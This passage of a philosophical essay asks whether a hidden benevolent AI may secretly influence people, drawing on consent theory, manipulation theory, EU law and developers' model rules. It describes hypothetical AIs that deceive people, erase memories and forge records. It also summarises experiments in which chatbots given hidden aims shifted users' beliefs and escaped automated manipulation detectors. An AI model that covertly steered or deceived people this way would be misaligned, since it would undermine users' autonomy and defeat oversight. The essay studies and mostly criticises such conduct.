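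It is less clear that secrecy makes people's decisions less their own. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy in her decisions. Dworkin also doubts that someone who picks the wrong medicine because of bad information lacks autonomy in choosing it. If they are right, the man with the drained battery chooses his taxi autonomously, but he still loses the chance to complain or to make sure that nobody does it to him again.

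Paternalism can also work without much secrecy. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care that used a default, an option that applies unless the patient picks another. Telling people that someone had chosen the default because it is usually effective didn't weaken its effect. Revealing a superintelligence would be a much bigger disclosure, but the result suggests that an AI could sometimes influence people while being honest with them.

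Medical practice permits some secrecy under strict conditions. In England, carers may hide heart tablets in the food of a man with dementia who keeps spitting them out, but only if he lacks the capacity to decide about the medicine and taking it is in his best interests. Good practice is to consult his family and a pharmacist, record the reasons and review the decision regularly, so the secret is kept from almost no one but him.

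Competent adults fail the first of these conditions by definition. English law asks whether a patient can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to weigh it up, and communicate a decision. This test doesn't compare patients with anyone else, so they don't lose capacity when they are treated by a brilliant surgeon. For the same reason, the existence of a superintelligence wouldn't make everyone incompetent, as a defender of the AI might argue.

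Therapeutic privilege is closer to Tegmark's reason for hiding the AI. It lets a doctor withhold information from a competent patient because the information would harm him. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court accepted that a doctor may do this if she reasonably believes that telling the patient would seriously damage his health. It also ruled that she can't use this exception to stop him from making an informed choice that she considers bad for him.

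The privilege therefore covers serious harm to a particular patient, while the case for a hidden AI rests on a prediction that people in general would find life less meaningful if they knew about it. The news might put a few people in real danger, such as a man already close to suicide, and the AI might have grounds for keeping it from them. That wouldn't justify keeping it from their neighbours, but the neighbours would tell them, so an AI that wanted to protect a few fragile people would have to deceive everyone.

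### What could stand in for a yes

Most of these objections would disappear if the AI asked people and they agreed, but it would have to explain itself first, and then it would no longer be hidden. Even informed consent might mean less than it seems to. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that users, however well informed, may be unable to make a meaningful decision about robots that smile, hold people's gaze and otherwise trigger human social instincts. In one experiment it describes, a robot using a script matched to people's cultural background got them to go on helping it for nearly 30% longer. A superintelligence asking for consent could presumably find the words most likely to get it.

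Silence can sometimes count as consent. If a landlord emails his tenants that he will paint the stairs green unless somebody objects by Friday, and nobody does, he can go ahead. The tenants know about the plan, have time to reply and lose nothing by replying. The silence of people under a hidden AI isn't consent, because nobody has told them there is anything to object to. The philosopher David Hume ridiculed the idea that people accept a government just by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying on it, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. People under a hidden AI are in a worse position than Hume's passenger, because they don't even know about the authority they are supposed to have accepted.

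Hypothetical consent, the consent that a person would give if asked and informed, looks more promising because doctors already seem to rely on it. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) starts from two objections to it. One is that consent changes what others may do because somebody actually gives it. If you are thirsty, water that you would have had under other conditions doesn't help. The other objection is that hypothetical consent adds no reason of its own. An unconscious woman who needs a transfusion would agree to it because she wants to live, and that wish already seems reason enough to save her.

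Enoch answers the second objection by imagining two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion. One is terrified of needles but might be glad to lose the fear. The other is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions and is central to how she sees herself. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the frightened man, but that treating the believer is much more troubling, even if her religion is wrong. The same would apply to a Jehovah's Witness, whose religious reasons are different. Even if doctors don't share a believer's reasons, they have to respect that her refusal would come from her deepest commitments, and asking what she would agree to is one way to do that.

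A hidden AI could probably tell which of Ruth's wishes she would defend and which she would happily lose, perhaps better than her husband could. Enoch also thinks it is less wrong to hide a transfusion from the frightened man than from the believer, even if both would be upset to find out. By the same reasoning, a hidden AI would do a greater wrong to people who care deeply about knowing the truth about their lives than to people who would just find the news unpleasant.

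But Enoch thinks actual consent protects both nonalienation, which means living in line with your own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the final say over what is yours to decide. To show the difference, he imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. His deep commitments don't involve salt, but he has asked for it and it is his dinner. She couldn't justify refusing by saying that he would have decided differently under better conditions. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes be enough for nonalienation but never for sovereignty.

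Sovereignty matters less for the unconscious woman because she can't decide anything at the moment. People under a hidden AI can't decide whether to accept its influence either, but only because it hasn't told them it exists. The AI can't use their ignorance to justify acting without their consent, just as a doctor who sedated his patients to avoid asking their permission couldn't defend himself by saying they were unconscious.

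The AI might hope that people would approve afterwards, as adults are often glad that their parents made them learn to swim. Enoch doubts that later approval does much to justify acting without consent. He thinks giving the Christian Scientist a transfusion would be more troubling than giving one to the frightened man, even if she were perfectly happy about it afterwards. A hidden AI also has to reveal itself before anyone can approve. By then, the people it let die to stay hidden can't be asked, and it has spent years influencing the people who can. If it made Ruth want to write, it also helped cause her gratitude for being a writer.

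### Agreeing to what you can't see

Some Kantians think a hidden AI couldn't have people's consent even in principle. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. Kant wrote that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment. Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, who reached a similar conclusion in a 1985 article, take "cannot" literally. The lender might have been happy to give the money away, but he never got the chance to decide.

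Korsgaard tests this by supposing that the lender sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway. He is then either giving the borrower a present or pretending to believe him, not accepting a false promise. Korsgaard concludes that people can assent to what someone does to them only if they know what is going on and have some power over it, so they can't assent to any action that depends on their ignorance or powerlessness.

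People can't consent to the way the protector god gives them ideas in their sleep. An engineer who knew that the AI had designed her airbag could gladly accept the design as a gift, but she couldn't agree to be made to think the idea was her own, because the deception works only if she doesn't know about it. The AI's kindness doesn't change this. Korsgaard discusses a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find people who deserve his money, and she still calls his method "tricky and underhanded".

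Korsgaard allows some lies. She thinks you may lie to a murderer who comes to your door, hides his intentions and asks where his victim is, because he is trying to use your honesty as a tool. An AI could probably use the same defence for misleading a man planning a murder, but it couldn't use it for misleading his neighbours, who haven't deceived anyone.

Surprise parties are an obvious problem for Korsgaard's Kantian test. Suppose a woman tells her husband that they're having a quiet dinner with her mother, and he walks in on forty friends. By this test he couldn't have agreed to the lie, but few husbands would feel wronged. The philosopher Alan Strudler, in *Respectful Lying* (2016), uses lies about surprise parties to argue that the test is unworkable. He thinks a lie can respect someone's autonomy if the truth would undermine her choice and the lie gets her what she would reasonably think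 she has most reason to choose.

In another difficult case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, some young hikers get lost on a mountain and secretly follow a man who knows the way down, because they are too embarrassed to tell him. They prevent him from choosing whether to help them, but it seems harsh to say that they wrong him. One proposed solution is that preventing someone from making a choice is wrong only if the person has a right to make it. The man probably has no right to decide who walks a long way behind him. Ruth has no right to decide which strangers hear about her novel, either, but she does have a right to decide whether to marry. Kantians who accept this solution can object to an AI that secretly arranges marriages without objecting to every AI that helps people secretly.

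On another reading of Kant, which the same entry discusses, someone can't share your end if achieving it would defeat an aim of her own that she isn't willing to give up. A man who only wants a pleasant life could share a hidden AI's end, but a historian who has spent forty years trying to find out why a war ended couldn't if the AI had ended it and left false evidence. On this reading, secrecy would wrong some people and not others, and the AI could find out which people without asking them.

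Strudler has probably shown that the Kantian test is too strict, but surprise parties do little to justify a hidden AI, because they end. A husband whose wife throws him one learns about the secret that evening, and if he hated it he can ask her never to do it again. He would be unlikely to be grateful if she had secretly arranged his career and most of his friendships and never told him.

Psychologists can get consent to deception beforehand through authorised deception. Researchers tell volunteers that a study will mislead them about something, without saying what, and explain the deception at the end. Volunteers who object can decline to take part. Andrea Martin and Joel Katz (2010) tested whether this warning would spoil a placebo experiment, and found that it didn't change the size of the placebo effect on experimentally induced pain. This suggests that people can respond to a deception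 even when they know the study contains one, although a single laboratory study of pain can't show how warnings work elsewhere.

In a footnote, Korsgaard distinguishes agreeing to be deceived from agreeing to stay uninformed. A patient can tell her doctor, "don't tell me if I am fatally ill, even if I ask". If she asks later, she can't be certain that the answer is true. Korsgaard also wonders whether someone who agreed to unspecified lies would keep trusting the liar.

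A research volunteer who agrees to possible deception has to wonder about it for only an afternoon. People who had authorised an AI to deceive them for life might wonder whether it had arranged each promotion or lucky escape, and could lose much of the feeling of control that the deception was supposed to protect. They could keep both the consent and the feeling only by forgetting that they had agreed.

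### Voting to forget

Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether to build a hidden AI. The campaign is fair, everyone understands what the AI would do, and 70% vote to build it. The AI then erases everyone's memory of the referendum and begins operating.

Anna votes in a referendum to let an AI help people in secret. She knows that it will sometimes let people die to stay hidden, and she thinks a life that feels like her own is worth the risk. Forbidding her to make this choice would itself be paternalistic. Mill still thought that people shouldn't be able to sell themselves into slavery, which Dworkin explains as protecting a person's long-run autonomy from one of her own decisions. Anna is giving up far less than a slave does, since she will go on choosing her job and her friends. But she can't reverse her choice, unlike Ulysses, whose crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens.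 If her son dies at twenty in a crash that the AI could have prevented, she might want to take back her vote, but she won't remember that she cast one. She meets Korsgaard's two conditions for consent, knowledge and power, only on the day of the referendum.

The people who voted no have a much stronger complaint. Democracies often impose things on minorities, including taxes and wars, and the losing side usually puts up with this because it can keep arguing and may win next time. Here the losing side can't keep arguing, because the AI erases the memory of the argument. The AI also has to alter the minds of competent adults who have just refused, and it is hard to see how their neighbours could consent to that for them.

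The AI can't get round this by claiming that the dissenters would agree if they thought harder. Enoch calls it "entirely ludicrous" to think that forcing a policy on people in a political dispute doesn't limit their liberty if their own deeper commitments support it. Much like Sparrow, he thinks a dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if it fitted everyone's deep commitments, though he concedes that such a fit counts in favour of a political arrangement.

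Letting the dissenters keep their memories wouldn't work for long, because they would tell everyone else. The AI would then have to discredit or isolate three in every ten people. Requiring a unanimous vote would avoid this, but no country would ever get one.

The share of people who agreed to the AI would also shrink quickly. For simplicity, suppose everyone lives to exactly eighty, there are equal numbers of people at every age, and everyone over eighteen votes. Voters then make up 62/80 of the population, so the 70% who vote yes are only about 54% of everyone alive. After *t* years, the share who voted yes is 0.7 × (62 − *t*)/80. It falls below half within five years, to 28% after thirty, and to zero after sixty-two, when nobody alive has voted on the AI.

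People born under an old constitution never voted for it either, but they can read it and campaign to change it. Children born under the AI wouldn't know there was anything to change. Parents make many decisions for their children without asking, such as where they live and which religion they grow up in, but the children can usually undo these later. The AI could tell each of them the truth at eighteen, ask for their consent, and erase their memory of the conversation if they agreed. But some would refuse, and the AI would have the same problem with them as with the first dissenters.

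A better version of the plan would restore everyone's memories every ten years and hold another vote. People could then withdraw, and those born since the last vote would get a say. But the AI would have had ten years to influence the voters, and someone who would have wanted to leave in the second year would have to wait eight more without knowing it. Each vote would also tell people what the AI had been hiding to spare them. If they took it well, there would be little reason to keep hiding it. If they took it badly and still voted to forget again, that would be real evidence for the original plan, though a voter who had just learned why her son died might disagree.

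The country could also let a few people keep their memories and check the AI's work, much as the family of the man with dementia knows about his tablets. This would make the plan easier to defend, but everyone else would then be living under a secret committee as well as the hidden AI.

Without such witnesses, the AI would hold the only record of the referendum, and an AI that nobody had voted for could forge an identical record. If Anna discovered the AI and demanded an explanation, it could show her the result and her own ballot, but she couldn't tell whether she had ever filled the ballot in.

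## When hidden help counts as manipulation

People often influence each other without asking permission, as when they recommend a film or show disapproval when a friend orders a third drink. So an AI that influences people without their consent isn't necessarily manipulating them. Whether it is depends on how it influences them, and philosophers disagree about which methods count as manipulation.

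### Getting a man to see a doctor

Suppose Martin is fifty-two and has a mole on his shoulder that has grown over the summer. He hasn't seen a doctor for eleven years. The assistant on his phone has spotted the mole in his holiday photos and wants him to get it checked. It has several ways to go about this:

- It could persuade him. It shows him photos of the mole from June and September, and explains that doctors can usually cure skin cancer if they find it early.
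- It could coerce him, by locking his phone until he books an appointment.
- It could deceive him, by telling him that his employer's insurance requires a check-up by Friday.
- It could manipulate him. It knows that he worries about his daughter late on Sunday nights, so it waits until then and puts a true story about a father who died of skin cancer at the top of his news feed. Martin books an appointment on Monday, thinking he came across the story by chance.

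*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) starts from two ways to influence a person's decision: changing their options, or changing how they understand those options. A persuader may do either, but does it openly and leaves the decision to the other person. The assistant could give Martin arguments, or offer to book him a taxi to the clinic, and he could still say no.

A coercer leaves someone only one acceptable option. If Martin's phone were locked, he would still be making up his own mind, because he would know what was happening and could in principle hold out. Susser and colleagues point out that some Germans refused to give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis even under threat of death. A manipulated person can't resist like this because he doesn't know he is being influenced.

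Deception means deliberately getting someone to believe something false. A lie is the obvious way to do this, but a true statement can also deceive. For example, the assistant might truthfully mention that three of Martin's colleagues booked check-ups this week, knowing he will wrongly conclude that the company expects one. Susser and colleagues think manipulators often use deception but don't need it, and everything in the Sunday night story was true.

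In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk argues that hidden influence always involves deception in a broad sense, because the person has a false idea, or no idea, of what the influencer is doing. If he is right, a hidden AI deceives people nearly every time it influences them, even if it never lies. This seems fair when Martin thinks the story reached him by chance. It is less convincing if he never wonders why the story was there, since it is odd to say that someone is deceived about a question he hasn't asked.

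### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator secretly interferes with how someone makes a decision, exploiting weaknesses in their thinking or emotions to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. In one of their examples, Uber told drivers who were trying to log off that they were only $10 away from making $330. The figure was arbitrary, but the message played on people's preoccupation with reaching goals. A fitness app could use the same weakness to keep Martin walking another ten minutes.

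Some philosophers would treat those two cases differently because walking is good for Martin. Robert Noggle's theory is that a manipulator pushes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from how the manipulator thinks they ought to be. Under this theory, an AI that frightened Martin because it thought he ought to be frightened wouldn't be manipulating him, so a great deal of hidden help wouldn't count as manipulation.

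Susser and colleagues reject the theory because they think someone can be manipulated into a better decision. They imagine that you love martinis, worry about your weight, and plan to spend the evening drinking, though you think you shouldn't. Your friends find out and share articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing you will probably see them. You read them without suspecting a plot and decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues say your friends have manipulated you, although you made a better decision by your own standards. If other friends had openly waved martinis in front of you, they would have led you to a worse decision without manipulating you.

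The friends with the articles are like a hidden benevolent AI on a small scale. They mean well, they are right about what is good for you, and the articles are accurate, as far as we can tell from the example. If Susser and colleagues are right about this case, the friends are still manipulating you.

But it isn't clear that these friends exploited a weakness. You already thought you should drink less, and they gave you relevant facts. If any worry a person responds to counts as a weakness, almost everyone who shares an article without saying why is a manipulator, including Martin's wife if she left a leaflet about moles on the kitchen table. If only real flaws in someone's judgment count, such as Martin's anxiety late on Sundays, the friends may not have manipulated you, and an AI that shows Martin the same story on a calm Tuesday morning may not be manipulating him.

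Klenk quotes a companion article in which Susser and colleagues give a stricter definition, under which influence is hidden only if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. By this definition, the wife's influence isn't hidden, because Martin could easily guess who left the leaflet. The AI's influence still is, because he could ask himself all week why he saw that story and never find out, especially if he didn't know that the AI existed.

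Some of what a hidden AI does wouldn't be manipulation even by this definition. When it keeps Ruth's editor from falling ill, it doesn't interfere with how Ruth makes decisions. The drunk man with the flat battery is a harder case. The AI has secretly changed his options, but he knows he can't drive and thinks normally about what to do next. Someone could reasonably object to the flat battery without calling it manipulation.

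### Manipulation as careless influence

Klenk denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, but her father thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She can see what he is doing. In another borrowed example, a man is competing for promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of his motive. She relapses and he gets the job.

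Susser and his coauthors would probably say about the colleague in Klenk's example what they say about the friends who wave martinis. If the woman couldn't resist, he coerced her, and if she could, he persuaded her with bad reasons. But they also describe persuasion as the model of respectful influence, and it is hard to call what he did respectful. Klenk's examples therefore seem to show that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, at least as most people use the word.

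Klenk admits that a problem arises if manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. If Janice knows what her father is doing and goes along willingly, it isn't obvious what he has done wrong. If she goes along unwillingly, he seems to have coerced her. Klenk's solution is that manipulators are careless. They choose a method because it will work, without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to do what the manipulator wants. Janice's father could have told her about crime rates in the part of New York where she was going to stay, but he used guilt because it was more effective.

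By this standard, the same story in Martin's news feed could be manipulation or not, depending on how the assistant chose it. Suppose the assistant picked the story because it explains which changes in a mole are dangerous, and would have dropped it if it were likely to scare him without informing him. That influence is careful, so it may not count as manipulation on Klenk's account, even though Martin doesn't know about it. If the assistant instead tried a thousand stories on people like Martin and showed him this one because it led to the most appointments, the influence would be careless, even if the appointment saved his life.

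If Tegmark's protector god chooses its methods only by how happy they make people, it is careless in Klenk's sense, even if it is kind. Klenk (2025) similarly says in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that existing systems may use manipulative means even when they aim to promote healthier behaviour or emotional well-being.

An AI that cared about people's reasons would also find it harder to stay hidden, because where a story came from affects how much weight it deserves. If Martin thinks he came across the story by chance, he may take it as a sign that skin cancer is common among men his age. If he knew that a program had chosen it because of his photos, he would learn that his own mole looks suspicious, which is more specific and more useful. So an AI trying to help him reason well would usually have to tell him that it was involved. On Klenk's account, some hidden help is in principle not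 manipulation, but probably less than it first appears.

The two accounts give roughly these verdicts on some of the hidden help described earlier:

| What the AI does | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness? | Careless about the person's reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps Ruth's editor healthy | No | No |
| Drains a drunk man's battery | Hidden, but he still thinks normally | Probably, as a flat battery gives him no insight into the danger |
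| Tells him about a real police check | Hidden, but the weakness is hard to find | Probably not |
| Fills his news feed with crash victims for months | Yes | Depends on whether it wants to inform him or upset him |
| Changes his mind as he reaches for the keys | Yes, in effect, since it bypasses his judgment | Yes |

### Whether manipulated people lose their autonomy

Many people object to manipulation because they think it takes away autonomy. In *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that this link is a matter of fact, like most bottles being plastic, rather than true by definition, like bachelors being unmarried. Anyone who claims that a technology undermines autonomy therefore needs evidence.

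Klenk and Hancock's main example is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, which helps people free themselves from social convention. It reminds a user named Cordula of her goals, prompts her to question them, and suggests changes that, according to its algorithm, she has good reason to make. She drops several old friends to train for a triathlon. She has thought about her reasons and endorses them, so she seems autonomous by the usual philosophical standards. Klenk and Hancock still have a "nagging sense" that the app has manipulated her.

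This example is a weak objection to Susser and colleagues' definition. Cordula chose the app and knows what it is for, so by their definition it may not be manipulating her. Klenk and Hancock's other argument is stronger. Even if Cordula endorses her reasons, someone can ask how she came to endorse them and whether her grounds for doing so were her own, and so on without end. Manipulation could have entered at any step. A definition of autonomy that ruled it out at every step would be too demanding for anyone to meet.

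Susser and colleagues hold that an autonomous person would endorse her aims and her reasons for acting if she reflected on them. Researchers can therefore gather evidence by revealing a hidden influence and asking people whether they still stand by their decision. Martin might well say that he is glad he went to the doctor but annoyed about the Sunday night story, which would mean he endorses the aim but not the method. Researchers can also track people's judgment over several years. Klenk worries that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may become worse at thinking for themselves, which a study of a single conversation couldn't detect.

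### Experiments on chatbots with hidden aims

Researchers have begun to test how easily a chatbot with a hidden aim can influence people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people considered imaginary situations, such as choosing a product or handling a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three chatbots and rated the options again. The first chatbot tried to help, the second secretly aimed to steer them to a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

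In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the chatbot that had only a hidden aim, compared with 28.3% with the honest one. In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Both gaps have an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of 0.68, where 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The abstract gives different financial figures, 62.3% and 35.8%, but those would produce an effect of about 0.54, so 61.4% and 28.3% are probably correct.

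The chatbot with the psychological tactics did no better than the one that had to improvise. It fabricated information in only 3.9% of its replies about money and 1.9% of its replies about emotional problems. Its most common tactic was to make people feel good. A rule against lying would therefore have stopped very little of what it did.

Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the financial situations, 86.8% found the chatbot with only a hidden aim helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so some people may have been suspicious without saying so, as people often are when they notice a switched photograph in choice blindness experiments. The choices were also hypothetical, and people might have been more careful with their own money. Three of the four options were harmful, so people who changed their minds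 for no particular reason would often have chosen a harmful one.

Sabour and colleagues tested only harmful aims. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing hidden help. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for advice on subjects such as money, health and loneliness. The researchers gave the model a harmful hidden aim (such as making the user dependent on it), a prosocial hidden aim, or no hidden aim. In some versions, the model also had a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

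Chatbots with harmful hidden aims doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief. Across everyone in the study, beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. This average includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it measures how much views shift after talking to a chatbot rather than how much manipulation adds. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of people with large shifts account for much of the average.

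Shen and colleagues told the chatbots to use manipulative tactics whether their aims were prosocial or harmful, so the study compares good and bad manipulation rather than hidden and open help. They didn't measure whether anyone was better off afterwards. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, the harmful aims produced the largest shifts in belief. This may be because people already agreed with many of the prosocial messages, which would leave less room to change their minds.

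Shen and colleagues also had four language models predict from the conversations how far each person's belief would move. The predictions correlated moderately with the actual changes (0.38 to 0.46), and including the person's age, job and personality made little difference. The correlations were lowest (0.18 to 0.34) when the chatbot had a user's profile and a prosocial hidden aim, which is the condition most like a hidden benevolent AI. A superintelligence would presumably predict people much better, but current models would often mispredict the effect of their own secret help.

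An outsider could not easily have spotted the influence in a transcript either. Shen and colleagues ran automated manipulation detectors on all the conversations, and with one weak exception, the detectors' scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed.

### What happens when the aim is no longer hidden

If manipulation works by staying hidden, exposing it should weaken it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people ask for advice from a version of Google's Gemini that secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about savings towards risky investments. After the third reply, about half the participants began to see labels that marked manipulative phrases, named the tactic and stated the hidden aim it might serve.

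People who didn't see the labels moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, while those who saw them moved 3.3 points. The difference was about 12 points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 16), a medium effect size of 0.50. People who didn't see the labels rated the chatbot's good intentions an average of 5.0 out of 7. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, so people couldn't take their added confidence as evidence that they hadn't been steered.

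The labels revealed a hidden aim, but they also warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the study can't separate the two effects. The labels were also unrealistically accurate, because the researchers took them from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies by reading them instead, they agreed only moderately. The researchers also chose statements that had moved people a lot in the earlier study, so the 15.3 points may be higher than usual.

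All the aims in the experiment were also harmful. People who discover that a chatbot is pushing them into bad investments have a good reason to stop listening. Martin has much less reason to cancel his appointment if he finds out that his assistant steered him toward it. So the experiment shows that hiding an aim can matter a great deal when the influence is harmful, but not how much it matters when the influence is good.

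At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell further among people who hadn't seen the labels. This is the kind of evidence Klenk and Hancock asked for, because it suggests people had accepted the advice for reasons they no longer endorsed once they understood its aim. Researchers could easily run a similar test with a benevolent aim. They could have a chatbot mislead people into doing something good for them, such as booking an overdue check-up, then reveal the deception and ask whether they minded.

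None of these three studies did that. Researchers concerned about manipulation focus mostly on bad actors. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies influence and manipulation as malicious use.

### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act contains a ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. It covers an AI system only if four conditions are all met:

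1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

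The Sunday night story arguably meets the first three conditions, but a visit to the doctor doesn't normally cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't cover most covert influence that really is good for people. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission discusses a very similar case, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Quitting is unpleasant, but the Commission doesn't count temporary discomfort as significant harm when the health benefits outweigh it.

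The fourth condition would add nothing if secretly impaired judgment counted as a significant harm in itself, because the second condition already requires impaired judgment.

Good intentions don't exempt an AI from the ban, because the Act doesn't require anyone to have meant harm. If the assistant's stories frightened Martin into an unnecessary operation that left him disabled, its developer couldn't use the assistant's wish to help as a defense. The Act does excuse influence that turns out well or was likely to. A hidden AI would also have to obey other laws, such as those on data protection, which might well stop it from searching Martin's photos for moles.

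Under Article 50 of the Act, providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-detectable form. Those who deploy AI must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. They must also tell people when they are exposed to systems that recognise emotions from biometric data.

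None of these duties would require the assistant to explain why Martin saw that story. He already knows that his assistant is an AI, and a human journalist wrote the story. If the assistant had worked out from his voice that he was anxious, he would have a right to know that it was reading his emotions, but not necessarily what it did with the result. Article 50 mostly requires companies to reveal that an AI is present, so it would rule out an AI that posed as a human in conversation, but Martin's problem is that he doesn't know what his AI is trying to do.

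### What developers tell their models

Some AI companies publish stricter rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. This covers white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. Under this rule, Claude couldn't invent an insurance deadline for Martin or mislead him about his colleagues' check-ups.

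The constitution also tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rough test, Anthropic says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The assistant in the Sunday night story fairly clearly fails this test, because it would probably not be comfortable telling Martin that it had waited until he was worried about his daughter.

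The test is less decisive against a protector god. An AI might be comfortable with what it had done and stay silent only because it thought people would be happier not knowing. Someone planning a surprise party is in the same position until the party starts. Anthropic words the test as a warning sign rather than a definition, which seems right, because unwillingness to disclose is a good reason to look for manipulation but doesn't prove it. The rule against creating false impressions is a bigger obstacle, because a hidden AI could hardly answer questions about its own existence without breaking that rule.

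The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, have similar rules. By default, a model shouldn't mislead users by saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It must also never steer users to pursue its own agenda, and steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. The rule against withholding information would be a problem for the hidden AI, because Martin would want to know about the assistant's suspicion about his mole. That would be true even if getting the mole checked is Martin's agenda and not the AI's, as a defender of the hidden AI could argue.

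Written instructions don't guarantee that a model follows them. Shen and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to pursue a hidden aim in some conversations. Two people read a sample of the conversations and rated how strongly the model had pursued a hidden aim, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.5 when the model had been given a hidden aim and 1.4 when it hadn't.

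## Whether secrecy does more good than harm

A defender of a hidden AI could accept that it manipulates people without their consent and still argue that they are better off not knowing about it. The most detailed published argument for this kind of secrecy is about a drug rather than an AI.

### A drug that makes people kinder

Persson and Savulescu worry that technology is making it easier for one person to cause "ultimate harm", meaning human extinction or a world so bad that life in it isn't worth living. They think preventing this may require moral bioenhancement, such as drugs that increase sympathy, which they wanted scientists to look for. They argue that if moral bioenhancement is necessary, everyone should have to undergo it. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, Crutchfield (2019) asks whether people should know they are receiving it. He assumes that the drug is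 safe and effective and that nothing else would prevent the catastrophe.

Crutchfield compares two programmes. In the open one, doctors give children the drug at about the age when they get their vaccinations, and record it. In the secret one, children get the drug with their vaccines, but nobody tells them or their parents, and only a few people in the country know. He also suggests putting the drug in the water supply or the ventilation of public buildings.

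He treats this as a public health question, like quarantine, and compares the programmes on values that public health ethicists use. He thinks secrecy does better on four of them:

- Utility: some people would refuse a drug they knew about, as some refuse vaccines, and any of them might cause the catastrophe. Others would take it against their will and suffer from knowing that they had.
- Liberty: the state would have to fine, isolate or imprison people who refused an open programme, but nobody refuses a secret one. Secrecy also makes the catastrophe less likely, and "dead people have no liberties".
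- Equality: under an open programme, rich people could afford the fines, and some doctors would quietly decline to give the drug.
- Fairness: if nobody can avoid the drug, nobody leaves the burden to others.

Crutchfield concedes that openness does better on transparency, perhaps on trust, and possibly on solidarity, since people might unite to protest against the programme. He gives no method for weighing these values against the four on which secrecy does better. He says only that those four have been more central to moral and political philosophy, so anyone who prefers openness has to explain why the others matter more.

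Crutchfield also thinks secrecy is better for autonomy. Suppose a man becomes kinder after taking the drug. If he knows why, he may see his kindness as something the government put there. If he doesn't, he will probably accept it as his own, and Crutchfield counts values as authentic when people embrace them in this way.

Much of this argument depends on the drug being compulsory. Openness restricts liberty only because the state punishes people who refuse, and an AI that offered its help openly could let them refuse. The argument from utility also works only if refusals are dangerous. If an AI prevents an accidental nuclear war, nobody can endanger others by opting out, so telling people about it doesn't create that risk. Crutchfield's argument fits an AI that changes people's motives, as the God Machine does, much better than one that prevents accidents.

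Crutchfield argues only that *if* the drug should be compulsory, it should be secret. He points out that someone who finds secret drugging unacceptable can use the same claim to conclude that the drug shouldn't be compulsory.

### Zambrano's objections

In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, Zambrano (2019) denies that this is a public health matter. He thinks a public health measure may restrict people's liberty only if the harm is specific, the way it would happen is identifiable, and there is direct evidence that it is imminent or would be without the measure. Vaccination against whooping cough meets these conditions, but the drug does not, because ultimate harm could be almost anything, at almost any time.

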